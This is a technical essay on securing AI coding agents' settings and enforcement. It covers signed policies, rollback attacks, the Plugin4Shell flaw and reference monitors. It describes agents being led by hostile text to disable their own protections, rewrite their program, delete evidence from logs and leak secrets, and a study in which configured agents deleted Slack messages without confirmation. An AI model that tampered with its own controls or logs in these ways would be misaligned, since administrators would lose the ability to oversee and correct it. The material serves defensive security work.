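A program that fails closed can also block people who have no policy to enforce. In August 2026, the forum user webolabo reported in *Codex Browser blocked on Personal Pro* that Codex had blocked its browser and its Computer Use feature, which lets the agent operate other programs on the screen. According to the error message, Codex had refused access because it couldn't verify the administrator's policy. But this was a personal account, with no company workspace and no administrator policy on the computer.

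The user restarted and updated Codex, reinstalled the browser extension and tried several networks. The cause turned out to be an old environment variable that pointed to a copy of Codex that no longer existed. Removing the variable fixed the problem on that computer. Other people had reported similar errors on macOS and Linux, where the cause may have been different.

A clearer message would have distinguished "your administrator forbids this" from "the program couldn't complete its check", because the user needed to repair the program rather than ask for permission.

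### Starting in a restricted mode

A program that can't load a valid policy can start in a restricted mode instead of running without a policy or refusing to run. CoCo Desktop, an application from the data company Snowflake, reads a managed settings file at startup. According to Snowflake's *Managed settings*, if the file is malformed or unreadable, or lacks its version number, the application starts in a restricted mode, shows a banner and denies actions by default.

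| | Claude Code, November 2026 | Codex, spring 2026 | CoCo Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server unreachable, no usable cached copy | Starts without the server's policy, or exits if administrators require a fresh one | Starts without cloud requirements (June documentation) or stops (April code) | Doesn't arise, since the policy is a local file |
| Malformed policy | Refuses to start if the policy is on the device | Stops if the policy is from the cloud (April code) | Starts in restricted mode |
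| File exists, but access denied | Starts without that source's policy | Not specified in OpenAI's documentation | Starts in restricted mode |
| Several valid sources | Uses the highest-ranked one by default | Merges them field by field | Reads one file |

Visual Studio Code takes a similar approach with its Restricted Mode, and Gemini CLI stops a headless run, but both respond to a project the user hasn't trusted rather than to a missing company policy. For an agent, a restricted mode would be most useful after a denied file read or a failed first fetch, the two cases in which Claude Code now starts without the missing policy. The developer could open the program, read an explanation and sign in again, but the agent could not yet run commands or edit files.

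## Signed settings and integrity checks, from software updates to agents

An agent that refuses a malformed policy will still accept a well-formed one that an attacker has edited. If the attacker deletes a deny rule, the file is still valid JSON and its remaining values pass validation. To detect the change, the agent needs evidence that the file is the one the administrators issued. Software distributors have long faced this problem with tampered updates, and most of their methods also work for agent settings.

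### What a hash, a keyed code and a signature each prove

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value called a hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256. If a settings file's hash matches the one an administrator recorded earlier, its contents haven't changed. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who edits the settings can also replace a hash stored beside them. The recorded hash therefore has to be kept somewhere the attacker can't change it.

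A keyed code, or message authentication code, adds a secret key to the calculation. An attacker without the key can't compute the right code for an altered file, so it is safe to store the code next to the file. But the program checks the code by computing it again with the same key, so anyone who can check a keyed code can also forge one.

A public-key signature removes this weakness by using two keys. The issuer signs with a private key, and the program checks the signature with a public key, which can't produce signatures. An organisation can copy its public key to 5,000 laptops without giving anyone the power to issue a policy. It still has to stop attackers from replacing that public key with their own, for example by storing it where ordinary user accounts can't overwrite it.

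| Method | Who holds which key | What a match proves | How an attacker could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | No keys | The contents are the ones whose hash someone recorded | Replace the recorded hash |
| Keyed code | The issuer and every checking program share one secret | Someone with the secret approved these contents | Read the secret on any machine that checks |
| Signature | The issuer holds the private key, and checking programs hold the public key | Someone with the private key approved these contents | Steal the private key, or replace the public key on the machine |

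### Chrome's protected preferences: a key on the same machine

Since the mid-2010s, Google's Chrome browser has stored a keyed code for each protected setting. It began doing so because unwanted programs on Windows often edited the preferences file in the user's profile to change the home page or search engine, or to add extensions. Chrome computes each code from the setting's name and value, an identifier for the machine, and a secret that comes with the browser. If a code doesn't match at startup, Chrome can return the setting to its default.

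Because the calculation includes the setting's name, an attacker can't reuse one setting's code for another. The machine identifier stops an attacker from copying a protected setting and its code from a different computer. But Chrome must compute a new code whenever the user changes a setting, so the secret has to be on the user's machine, where a program running under the user's account can read it and produce valid codes. The check catches accidental damage and programs that edit the file without computing the codes, but not an attacker who has studied the scheme.

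An agent's user settings present the same difficulty, because users must be able to change them at any time. A keyed code would still catch some attacks. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, points out that hooks planted by Shai-Hulud malware can remain after the package that installed them is removed. If a keyed code covered the hooks, the agent program could reject the planted ones at its next start, until attackers learned to compute the code.

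The same check would catch edits that a model makes to the settings with its file-editing tool because of hostile text, as in the 2025 attack on Copilot. It would be weaker against an agent with an unsandboxed terminal, which could run a program to compute the code for the changed settings. Developers could make this harder by keeping the key in the operating system's credential store, if the store releases it only to the agent program. Managed settings are easier to protect because nobody needs to change them on the developer's machine, so administrators can sign them and keep the private key elsewhere.

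### The Update Framework: old files with valid signatures

A signature alone doesn't show that a file is current. Suppose version 38 of a company's policy allowed the agent to upload files to an outside server, and version 41 forbids it. In a rollback attack, an attacker who has kept version 38 puts it back, and its signature is still valid. In a freeze attack, the attacker blocks new versions so that the machine keeps the one it has.

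The Update Framework, an open specification for software updates that grew out of academic research around 2010, addresses both attacks. Its designers assumed that attackers would eventually steal some keys, so they divided the signing among four roles. An organisation could use the same roles for agent policies:

| Role | What it signs | Use for agent settings | Usual place for the key |
|---|---|---|---|
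| Root | The public keys of every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Determines who may issue policies | Offline |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the files to install | Approves a particular policy file | Preferably offline |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the targets lists | Keeps a machine from combining policies from different releases | Often on a server |
| Timestamp | The current snapshot, for a short period | Confirms that the machine has the latest release | On a server |

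Each signed file has a version number and an expiry date. A client stores the last version number it accepted and rejects anything lower, which stops the rollback to version 38. An administrator who wants the old rules back must reissue them as version 42.

The expiry date limits how long a freeze can last. If a policy is valid for 90 days and has no separate timestamp, an attacker who blocks updates just after its release can keep a machine on it for 90 days. With a timestamp that expires after one day, the freeze lasts at most one day. Administrators could instead give the policy a one-day expiry, but then they would have to sign it with the offline key every day. The timestamp key can stay on a server because someone who stole it could prolong a freeze but couldn't create a new policy. But if the timestamp server is down for more than a day, every machine is left without a current timestamp.

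A role can also require several signatures. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen and a separate 5% chance of being lost over a year, independently of the other keys.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the organisation can't sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key, which must sign | 5% | 5% |
| Two keys, both of which must sign | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three keys, any two of which must sign | 0.7% | 0.7% |

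Requiring a second key to sign a policy makes stealing one key much less useful, but it nearly doubles the chance that the organisation locks itself out. Keeping three keys and requiring any two reduces both risks. The benefit disappears if one administrator keeps all three keys on the same laptop, or if a web console signs whatever its user submits, because anyone who steals a console credential can then get a policy validly signed.

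### A loading procedure for signed settings

Let *m* be the exact bytes of a settings file, with version number *v*(*m*) and expiry time *e*(*m*), and let σ be its signature. Let *K* be the organisation's public key, *v*\* the highest version the machine has accepted, and *t* the current time. The program may accept the file only if

Verify(*K*, *m*, σ) succeeds, *v*(*m*) ≥ *v*\* and *t* < *e*(*m*)

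A program could load the settings in this order:

1. Read the file and its signature into memory once. Every later step uses this copy.
2. Verify the signature with a public key that the user's account can't replace.
3. Compare the version with the highest one previously accepted, and check the expiry date.
4. Validate the contents, including the type of each value and whether the program supports it.
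5. Apply the verified copy from memory, without opening the file again.
6. Record the version and the file's hash.

The program checks the signature before the version number because an attacker could write any version number in an unsigned file. This order also keeps the program from passing hostile input to the code that interprets the settings.

Suppose a laptop has accepted version 41 of its company's policy:

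| What happens to the file | Where the procedure catches it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes a deny rule from version 41 | Step 2 | The signature doesn't match the altered file, so the program rejects it |
| Someone restores version 38 | Step 3 | The signature is valid, but 38 is lower than 41, so the program rejects the file |
| Someone deletes the file | Step 1 | The record shows that the laptop had a policy, so the program treats its absence as a failure |
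| Someone edits version 41 after step 2 | Step 5 | The session uses the verified copy in memory, and the edited file fails at the next load |

After a rejection, the program can refuse to start, open in a restricted mode or continue with the last accepted copy.

The record from step 6 also lets the program tell a home user's machine from a company laptop whose policy has disappeared, because only the laptop has a record of accepting version 41. A disposable build machine starts without such a record, so administrators would have to include one in its image.

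An attacker who can edit the record can lower the stored version or delete the evidence that a policy ever existed. The record therefore has to be somewhere the user's account can't write. The agent normally runs under that account, so a small service with higher privileges has to keep the record. The clock needs similar protection, since setting it back would make an expired policy look current.

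A simpler program might verify the file and then open it again to apply the settings. An attacker could replace the file in the short interval between these steps, which is known as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Programs that reload their settings during a session, as Claude Code does, must repeat the whole verification procedure for every reload.

### Plugin4Shell: four agents that didn't check what Git delivered

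In September 2026, the security company AIR, also known as Air Security, published *Plugin4Shell*, which describes a flaw in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. These agents install plugins, which are add-on packages, from online catalogues called marketplaces. They had the right value for a plugin's integrity check but never compared it with the code they received.

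A marketplace can pin a plugin to one reviewed version by recording its commit hash, a 40-character value that Git computes from the version's contents and history. The agents passed this hash to Git without checking that the code they received matched it. Some hosts allow a branch, which is a movable label for a line of development, to have a name that looks like a commit hash. When a name matched both a branch and a commit, Git used the branch. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore deliver different code while the agent reported that it had installed the pinned version.

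Gemini CLI fetched the correct commit but then selected it through a temporary name that a branch could also have. The four agents needed the same extra step. Let *c* be the pinned hash and *H*(*d*) the commit hash of the delivered version *d*. The agent should install *d* only if

*H*(*d*) = *c*

Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the fix is to identify what is in the working folder after Git has finished and stop if it doesn't match the pinned hash. The agents had used the hash only for lookup and hadn't checked the result against it.

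AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, without any action from the user. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) adds that an installed plugin changes only when the marketplace updates its pin, so the marketplace must first accept a new version. An attacker who controls the repository could presumably submit a harmless version for review and then replace it with other code.

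GitHub pointed out that its hosting service rejects branch names that look like commit hashes. According to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the researchers replied that Copilot also supports repositories on other hosts. Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow these names. A marketplace could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, but AIR writes that this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and wouldn't help Gemini CLI.

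Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages in late September, gives the dates and release notes:

| Agent | Response | What users could see |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179, released on 16 June 2026 | The release notes don't mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | The change log mentions verifying plugin versions |
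| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No change log entry about the check |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring the product and won't fix it | Google directs users to its newer agent, Antigravity |

As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. AIR, which sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, had earlier counted 925 hijacked skills (packages of instructions for agents) that had reached 134,000 agents. Hijacking skills is also a supply-chain attack, so it is hard to accept AIR's description of the flaw as the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem.

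Pinning protects users only if the marketplace uses it. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that updates to Claude Code plugins had neither a pinned version nor a content hash, so reinstalling a plugin delivered whatever was then on its default branch. This seems to describe plugins whose marketplace entry has no pin, since Claude Code supports pins. For those plugins, the fixed version of Claude Code has no approved value to compare with the delivered code.

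### Why Claude Code withholds some cached settings

An integrity check can also fail because the file being checked influences the check. Claude Code keeps its last copy of the server-managed settings in the user's home folder, and these settings can include environment variables. One variable can send network traffic through a proxy, and another can make the program accept an extra certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of servers.

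Suppose malware edits the cached copy to set both. If Claude Code applied them at startup, its request for fresh settings would go to the attacker's proxy, which could pose as Anthropic's server and confirm the false settings. Anthropic prevents this by withholding such variables from the cached copy until the server has confirmed the settings for that session. The withheld groups include:

- proxy addresses, certificate authorities and client certificates
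- the address of the model service and the choice of cloud provider
- API keys and login tokens
- variables that determine which configuration folder or credentials the program uses.

A credential can matter as much as an address, because someone who replaced it could make Claude Code sign in to a different organisation and receive that organisation's policy without interfering with the connection. For the same reason, a settings file must not supply the public key used to verify its own signature.

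This precaution causes a problem for companies whose machines can reach Anthropic only through a proxy. They can't rely on the server-managed settings to supply the proxy's address, because Claude Code needs that address to fetch those settings. They can instead set the address in the device's own policy, the user settings or the shell. Using the device policy to supply it while Claude Code withholds the cached value requires version 2.1.223 or later.

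Malware running as the user can set a proxy in the user settings or the shell instead of in the cached copy, and Claude Code will use it for the fetch. The precaution keeps the cached copy from influencing its own check but doesn't protect the fetch from everything else on the machine.

Most other cached values apply immediately. Anthropic's description of the cache mentions no signature, so an attacker who edited the cache could probably weaken a permission rule until the next successful fetch. However, if the cache contains a list of MCP servers supplied by the organisation, Claude Code waits up to 30 seconds for the server to confirm the list, and otherwise starts without those MCP servers.

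### Which agents sign their settings

Neither Claude Code nor Codex appears to require a public-key signature on an organisation's settings. For server-managed settings, Claude Code relies on an encrypted connection to a server whose identity it can check. This protects the settings during delivery, but the saved copy contains no evidence of who issued it. For policies stored on the device, both products rely mainly on the operating system to keep ordinary users from editing the files.

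Codex comes closer with its cached cloud requirements. In the source code from spring 2026, the program attaches a keyed code to the cached file. The keyed code covers the file's contents, the user's account and an expiry time. The key is a fixed value in the source code, which OpenAI publishes. As with Chrome's preferences, the keyed code catches accidental changes and careless edits, but anyone who reads the source can forge it.

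Device-management systems can deliver signed settings even when the agent doesn't check signatures itself. On macOS, an agent's managed settings can be delivered in an Apple configuration profile. The profile may be signed, and macOS verifies the signature when it installs the profile. The agent then relies on macOS to protect the installed values.

Other projects, such as QuadSentinel, have proposed signatures inside the agent system. Molecule AI, which makes an agent platform, plans to have plugin authors sign their tool definitions. The platform would refuse a connection if a definition had changed since the last verified session. These checks would cover a tool's name, description and expected inputs, but not the user's enforcement settings.

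Vendors have reasons not to require signatures. A small company can write a policy file in a text editor, but signing it requires someone to create a key, protect it and replace it if it's stolen. If the operating system already prevents users from editing the file, a signature mainly protects against faulty deployment tools and attackers who can write to the system folder but can't replace the agent program or its public key. Signatures help more when the settings pass through servers and caches that the organisation doesn't fully control.

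### Environment variables outside the signed file

A valid signature covers only the bytes that the issuer signed. Let *S* be a signed settings file, and let *x* stand for everything else that affects the agent's configuration, including environment variables, command-line options and other settings files. The agent runs with

*E* = *f*(*S*, *x*)

where *f* is the program's rule for combining them. The signature on *S* can be valid while *x* changes *E*. A variable might select a different configuration folder, so that the program never opens *S*. In Claude Code, a variable that selects a cloud provider can keep the program from contacting the policy server at all. Another might change the search path so that an approved command runs a different program.

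An organisation could list the permitted environment variables in the signed file and have the program remove all others, as sudo does. This only works if the program reads the file from a fixed location before it acts on the environment. Some variables, such as those for the dynamic linker, affect the program before its own code starts, so a separate launcher has to remove them first.

The program can compute a second hash over *E*, after merging all the sources, and send it to the administrators. Two laptops with the same signed policy should produce the same hash unless something local differs. Many differences will be harmless, such as one developer's choice of model. Limiting the hash to enforcement settings, hooks and MCP servers would produce fewer false alarms, but it would not reveal the changed search path unless the hash covered that too.

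### CONTRA: ordinary configurations that led to harmful actions

A signature shows who issued a configuration, but the issuer may have made a mistake. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) studied configurations that contain no attack but still lead an agent to act dangerously. The agent in the study was modelled on OpenClaw, which reads text files describing its personality, user, memories and scheduled tasks. These files instruct the model rather than set permissions, but an organisation could sign them in the same way.

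The researchers took the 473 most downloaded skills from ClawHub, a public collection, and had a language model propose harmful actions for each. They kept 1,590 actions of at least moderate severity. For each search, they began with a fresh OpenClaw configuration and repeated these steps:

1. One model examines an earlier configuration and proposes realistic changes. Its instructions forbid prompt injection, manipulation and direct requests for the harmful action.
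2. Other models make the changes, producing five new configurations.
3. The agent works on a task in a simulated environment, where its tools return invented but realistic results.
4. A judge model decides whether the agent performed the harmful action and rates how safely it behaved.
5. The search ends if the agent performed the action and received a poor safety rating. Otherwise it continues from one of the stored configurations, favouring those that came closest, for up to 25 rounds.

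The search found a configuration that produced the harmful action in 39.2% of cases, and 75.1% of the skills had at least one such action. Successful configurations differed from the fresh installation in 2.5 files on average. A separate judge rated 91.8% of these configurations benign, meaning it found no direct instruction to do harm and no adversarial technique.

In one example, the search added a principle about "Digital Hygiene" to the agent's personality file and scheduled a regular cleanup of Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent then deleted messages in bulk. Of the successful configurations, 68.7% changed the schedule file. The agent tended not to contact the user during scheduled tasks, so it often acted without confirmation.

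A signature check would accept any of these files if an administrator had signed them, and an administrator who relied on scanning the skills would have missed most of the problems. On a subset of 100 skills, the antivirus service VirusTotal flagged 15% and OpenClaw's own scanner flagged 38%, while the search found harmful behaviour in 80%. The scanners have a different purpose, which is to detect malicious content in the skill file.

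The 39.2% figure is not the share of ordinary users whose agents would misbehave. Each search could try 125 configurations and was looking for harm. Even if each configuration had only a 0.4% chance of success, 125 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.996¹²⁵ ≈ 39%

The real search used earlier results to guide its attempts, so they weren't independent, but the calculation shows how the search could have a high success rate even if configurations rarely cause harm.

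"Benign" is also a questionable description of some of the results. The personality file in the Slack example discouraged the agent from asking for confirmation, which a careful reviewer might have questioned. In another Slack test, the agent impersonated a user without any configuration change, so the configuration can't have been the cause. Nöther and colleagues conclude that a misconfigured agent is a substantially greater risk than one attacked from outside, because prompt injection succeeded in only 7.8% of cases on the same subset. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it compares a search designed to find the worst configuration with a simpler attack.

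The main result is still convincing evidence that such configurations exist. The judge agreed with human ratings in 98.5% of 200 sampled runs, and four other models gave success rates between 32.5% and 75.3% on a smaller set. However, all the tools were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real service or an enforcement setting would have stopped the action. An organisation can test a configuration in a similar simulation before signing it, which would at least reveal the failures that the test triggers.

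### Remote attestation: proving to another computer what is running

All these checks run on the machine whose settings they verify. If malware replaces the agent program, the replacement can skip the signature check and report that it passed. Remote attestation is meant to give a server better evidence, usually from a security chip that ordinary software can't alter.

As the machine starts, each component computes a hash of the next one before running it and sends the hash to the chip. The chip combines it with a stored value. If *r* is the stored value and *h* the new hash, the next stored value is

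*r*′ = *H*(*r* ∥ *h*)

where ∥ means joining the two values. Software can add to this record but can't choose its result or return it to an earlier value without restarting the machine. When the organisation's server wants evidence, it sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs this number together with *r*, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number keeps an attacker from sending an old report, for the same reason that a policy needs a version and an expiry date.

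The server can compare *r* with the values it expects from approved software and withhold a credential from a machine that doesn't match. On many computers, the measurements cover the startup software and the operating system but not applications or their files. An agent's settings are included only if a trusted component hashes them before the agent applies them. If the agent sends a hash of its own settings instead, the server again has to trust the agent to report them correctly.

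The comparison is difficult because *r* changes often. Any update to the operating system, the agent or the policy can change it, as can the order of measurements. A fleet of identical build machines might have only a few valid values, but developers' laptops could have thousands. Servers therefore often check that the log of individual hashes produces the signed *r*, then examine the log itself.

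Attestation evidence also describes only what the machine loaded, so it can miss later changes. An attacker might exploit a flaw in the running agent and alter its settings in memory without changing any measured file. Attestation would then correctly report that the machine had loaded approved software and an approved policy, even though the agent was no longer following that policy.

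## Keeping enforcement out of the agent's reach

A signature protects an agent's settings only if a program checks it and acts on the result. In most agents, that program and the commands the model requests both run under the user's account. If hostile text takes over the model, those commands may be able to change the check, its stored record or the settings it covers. Security researchers have concluded from such flaws that a protection is only as strong as the barrier between the agent and the protection's settings.

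### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The rule applies an idea from the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, although some of them might be hostile and could write their own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the advice of an expert panel. Its chairman was E. L. Glaser, whom Saltzer and Schroeder later credited with fail-safe defaults. The panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. It had to meet three requirements, and agents have fallen short of each:

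| Requirement | Reason | Example from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof | A program that can alter the monitor can remove its own restrictions | GitHub Copilot could turn off its own approval prompts |
| Always invoked | The monitor can't stop an action it never checks | Codex ran Git outside its sandbox |
| Small enough to analyse and test completely | Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case | OpenClaw's guard missed dangerous settings as the product grew |

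Anderson counts programs that skip the check as part of the security mechanism, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to test. When Codex ran Git outside its sandbox, Git and every helper it could start were therefore part of the mechanism, even though a repository could choose the helper.

A Honeywell computer of the time had a similar fault. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own part of memory, but most of the operating system ran without this restriction, even when it was working for a user. The operating system and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to check completely, and testers had broken in several times.

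Engineers now use the term trusted computing base for the monitor and everything else that a protection depends on, such as the hardware and the operating system's core. If an agent's only protection is an instruction not to touch its settings, the model is part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this a weak foundation because a model's behaviour is a matter of probability. A monitor that correctly refuses a forbidden request 99% of the time sounds reliable, but an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts gets through at least once with probability

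1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A real attacker can also learn from each refusal and reword the request. They can do the same when a second model reviews the first one's actions, as in Claude Code's Auto mode.

### Eleven attacks and the principles they violated

Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 attacks on real agents and named the security principles that each one violated. An attack could violate several.

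| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data doesn't reach places that shouldn't have it | 11 |
| Least privilege | A program has only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | The system checks every request | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | Outsiders can't alter the trusted computing base or its policy | 3 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for people's mistakes | 1 |

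These counts are based on the descriptions of the individual attacks. The paper's summary table lists one fewer attack under complete mediation, one fewer under tamper resistance and one more under the human weak link. The counts don't show how common each fault is, because 10 of the 11 attacks come from the blog of co-author Johann Rehberger. They also depend on a broad reading of secure information flow, which in several cases includes accepting instructions from an unknown source.

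Two of the three tamper-resistance cases are clear. In one, Amp could edit its own settings. In the other, an attacker used hostile text to store instructions in the long-term memory of the ChatGPT app for macOS, which then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. In the third case, a malicious ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work, made Cursor leak secrets, but only if the developer had already turned off confirmations. It is unclear from the description which trusted component the attacker altered.

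For Amp, the paper recommends making security-critical settings files immutable to the agent and requiring human approval for any change. Nobody can guarantee that the model won't follow instructions in untrusted text, so the agent must not be able to write to the file that determines its permissions.

Christodorescu and colleagues make a similar recommendation for Devin, a coding agent with a tool that could make any network port on its machine public. Hostile text led Devin to start a web server that exposed its files, then use this tool to open the server to the internet. They suggest limiting the tool to a safe range of ports and allowing changes to that range only from outside the agent's sandbox.

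Human-approved changes are compatible with an immutable configuration only if they take a route that the agent can't use by itself. Otherwise, users can approve a configuration change without recognizing it, as in SymJack, where they approved a file copy without knowing that it would replace the agent's configuration.

### Four personal agents under attack

In May 2026, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reported tests of four personal agents with different designs:

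- OpenClaw offers many features and by default has no sandbox.
- IronClaw is a security-focused reimplementation that runs many of its tools in a sandbox.
- Nanobot has a core of fewer than 6,000 lines. Its sandbox is off by default, but the researchers turned it on, as its developers recommend.
- NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a container. It builds the configuration into the container's image and filters network traffic through a separate gateway.

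The researchers treated the model as wholly untrusted, like a computer user whom anyone might deceive. Their attacker knew the agent's source code and could send it chat messages or supply a malicious skill, but had no direct access to the machine. They ran each agent in a virtual machine, which they restored to a clean state before every test. A monitor in the operating system recorded file changes and network connections, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's account of its actions. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

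In the configuration test, the researchers sent the agent a chat message telling it to edit its own configuration file and disable its security measures. In another test, they told it to replace parts of its own program, a change that would take effect after a restart. In the log test, they put a secret into a conversation and then told the agent to delete the secret from the session log.

| Attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
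|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable protections in the configuration | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Failed |
| Rewrite the agent's program | Succeeded | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Delete content from the session log | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |
| Evade the security audit | Succeeded | Not applicable | Not applicable | Succeeded |
| Successes among all 16 attacks | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

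NemoClaw's results show that an agent can protect its settings and still leave its logs open to tampering. An attacker who can't loosen the rules can do whatever the rules already allow and then remove the evidence from the logs. The researchers recommend letting only the agent's runtime, the program around the model, write to the logs, and using storage that prevents or reveals later edits.

The researchers also propose keeping the set of tools fixed, so that a skill can't replace a trusted one, and checking the arguments of each tool call. Skills would declare the permissions they need, and each tool would see only the data its task requires. Some of these measures already exist in at least one of the four agents, so the researchers argue that combining them would improve security without new research. They didn't build and test such a combination.

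### The same model refused in one agent and complied in another

The main tests used an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B. When the researchers repeated them on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to five. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* understates this large drop when it concludes that the choice of model makes little difference to a substantial part of the attacks. However, the researchers had not adapted their prompts to GPT-5.5, partly to save money, so a persistent attacker would probably have succeeded more often.

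The IronClaw results are better evidence for the paper's argument. GPT-5.5 did not complete the configuration attack in OpenClaw but did in IronClaw, where six of the seven original attacks still worked. The model's resistance depended on the program around it, so an organisation can't assume that a model that refuses an attack in one product will refuse it in another.

The success counts don't compare the agents on equal terms. Nanobot had its optional sandbox turned on, while OpenClaw ran with its defaults. Four attacks didn't apply to IronClaw, in some cases because it lacked the necessary feature. The study also left out coding agents and web management interfaces, through which attackers could use a stolen OpenClaw token. The researchers say coding agents have more tightly controlled environments, which is hard to accept after the flaws in Copilot, Claude Code and Codex.

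Anderson warned that when testers fail to break into a system, its security remains unknown, because they may have missed a flaw. NemoClaw's resistance to the configuration attack therefore means only that this direct attempt failed. The researchers didn't try to combine several attacks into a longer chain.

### Five places to put the barrier

The table compares five ways an organisation can put a protection's settings beyond the agent's reach, by the attacker positions they affect: a repository contributor, an author of text that the agent reads, the holder of a stolen token, and a process running as the user. NemoClaw's test results support parts of the container and proxy rows. The rest of the table is inferred from how these mechanisms work.

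| Arrangement | What it stops | What it leaves | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another operating-system account owns the settings | Text authors and processes running as the user can't edit the file | A token that can change settings remotely, and processes that act without using the agent | An administrator has to make each change |
| A read-only mount, through which the agent can read the settings folder but not write to it | Text authors can't edit the settings through the agent, and neither can repository code with the same restricted view | Processes outside that view, and stolen tokens | The user has to change settings outside the session, and tools that save files there fail |
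| A container whose policy is outside it | Text authors, repository contributors and holders of the agent's token can't change what the container may reach | Everything inside the container, and processes running as the user outside it | Someone has to supply every folder, tool and credential the agent needs |
| A network proxy, which passes traffic only to approved addresses | Text authors and repository contributors can't send data to other addresses | Local damage, leaks through approved addresses, and processes that don't have to use the proxy | New sites don't work until someone approves them |
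| A separate policy service, which holds a credential and performs sensitive actions itself | No position on the user's machine, including a process running as the user, can exceed the service's rules | Harmful requests within the rules, local actions, and a stolen token that can change the rules | Requests take longer, and those actions stop if the service is down |

A container protects against a stolen agent token only if the agent doesn't control the container. In the attack on OpenClaw, the gateway controlled where commands ran, so the thief could send a request to move them out of the container. If the whole gateway had been inside a container with a policy enforced from outside, the same request could only have moved commands elsewhere in that container.

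A proxy also has to handle every kind of network traffic. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack in which hostile text made Claude Code put a secret into an internet address and pass that address to a command that needed no approval. When the computer looked up the address, the lookup carried the secret to the attacker's server. A proxy that filters only web requests would miss this, because the lookup happens separately.

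Web requests are a useful place to enforce rules for an agent that operates a browser. A rule about mouse clicks is of little use because the same click can open a menu or send a payment. ceLLMate, a research system for browser agents, instead enforces its rules on the resulting web requests. It relies on website developers to describe what those requests do.

### An outside rule that holds when every inside setting is loose

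Suppose hostile text has made an agent loosen all its own settings. The agent no longer asks for approval, its deny list is empty and its own sandbox is off. But it runs in a container that has access to only one project folder, and the container's only network connection goes through a proxy. The proxy allows connections only to the model's service and a package registry. The container's policy and the proxy's list are stored outside the container, where the agent can't change them.

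| What the agent tries | Agent's own rules | Outside rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the source code to an attacker's server | Allow | The address isn't on the proxy's list | Blocked |
| Read a cloud password in the developer's home folder | Allow | The folder isn't visible in the container | Blocked |
| Add the attacker's server to the proxy's list | Allow | The list is outside the container | Blocked |
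| Delete the project's files | Allow | The project folder is writable | Succeeds |
| Publish the source code through the registry | Allow | The registry is on the list | Succeeds if the agent has a publishing credential |

Let *U*(*t*) again be the set of actions that the agent may take without asking under settings *t*, and *O* the set that the outside rules allow. An unprompted action succeeds only if both allow it. If the agent can write any settings it likes, the actions within its reach are

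⋃ (*U*(*t*) ∩ *O*) ⊆ *O*, over every possible *t*

The limit *O* holds only while nothing the agent does can change *O*.

NemoClaw puts outside rules around the same agent as OpenClaw, so comparing the two offers a rough test of this. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, five attacks worked on OpenClaw but not on NemoClaw: rewriting the program, changing the configuration, reading environment variables, collecting a credential from the home folder and fetching an arbitrary web page. The comparison isn't exact, since the researchers used different chat services for the two agents and had to repair a setup fault in NemoClaw.

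Most of the 11 attacks that still worked used access the agent had inside the container. One user could get the agent to reveal another user's secret, and an attacker could make it send unwanted messages. The agent needs its chat service to do its job, so blocking the service would also block the owner.

An attack can also leave the container through files. The agent could add a harmful build script to the project, and the developer might later run it outside the container. Similarly, in the Claude Code flaw, a sandboxed command left behind a hook for the next session. Someone has to review what the agent has written before using it outside the container.

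### Administrators, broad access and the outer layer's own settings

A developer with administrator rights can rewrite the container's policy, stop the proxy or take over the protected settings file. If the developer's account can use those rights without a password, so can an agent running outside a container under the same account. Anderson's reference monitor design assumed physical protection and reliable identification of users, and he didn't claim that it solves this problem. He warned that the people who maintain a system could hide a way around its controls.

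The owner of a personal computer should be able to change the rules outside the agent, so the practical remedy is to run the agent without administrator rights. An organisation can go further by keeping its most sensitive credentials in a separate policy service. A developer who disables every control on a laptop still doesn't have the credential for the production database, although the laptop can request anything the service's rules permit.

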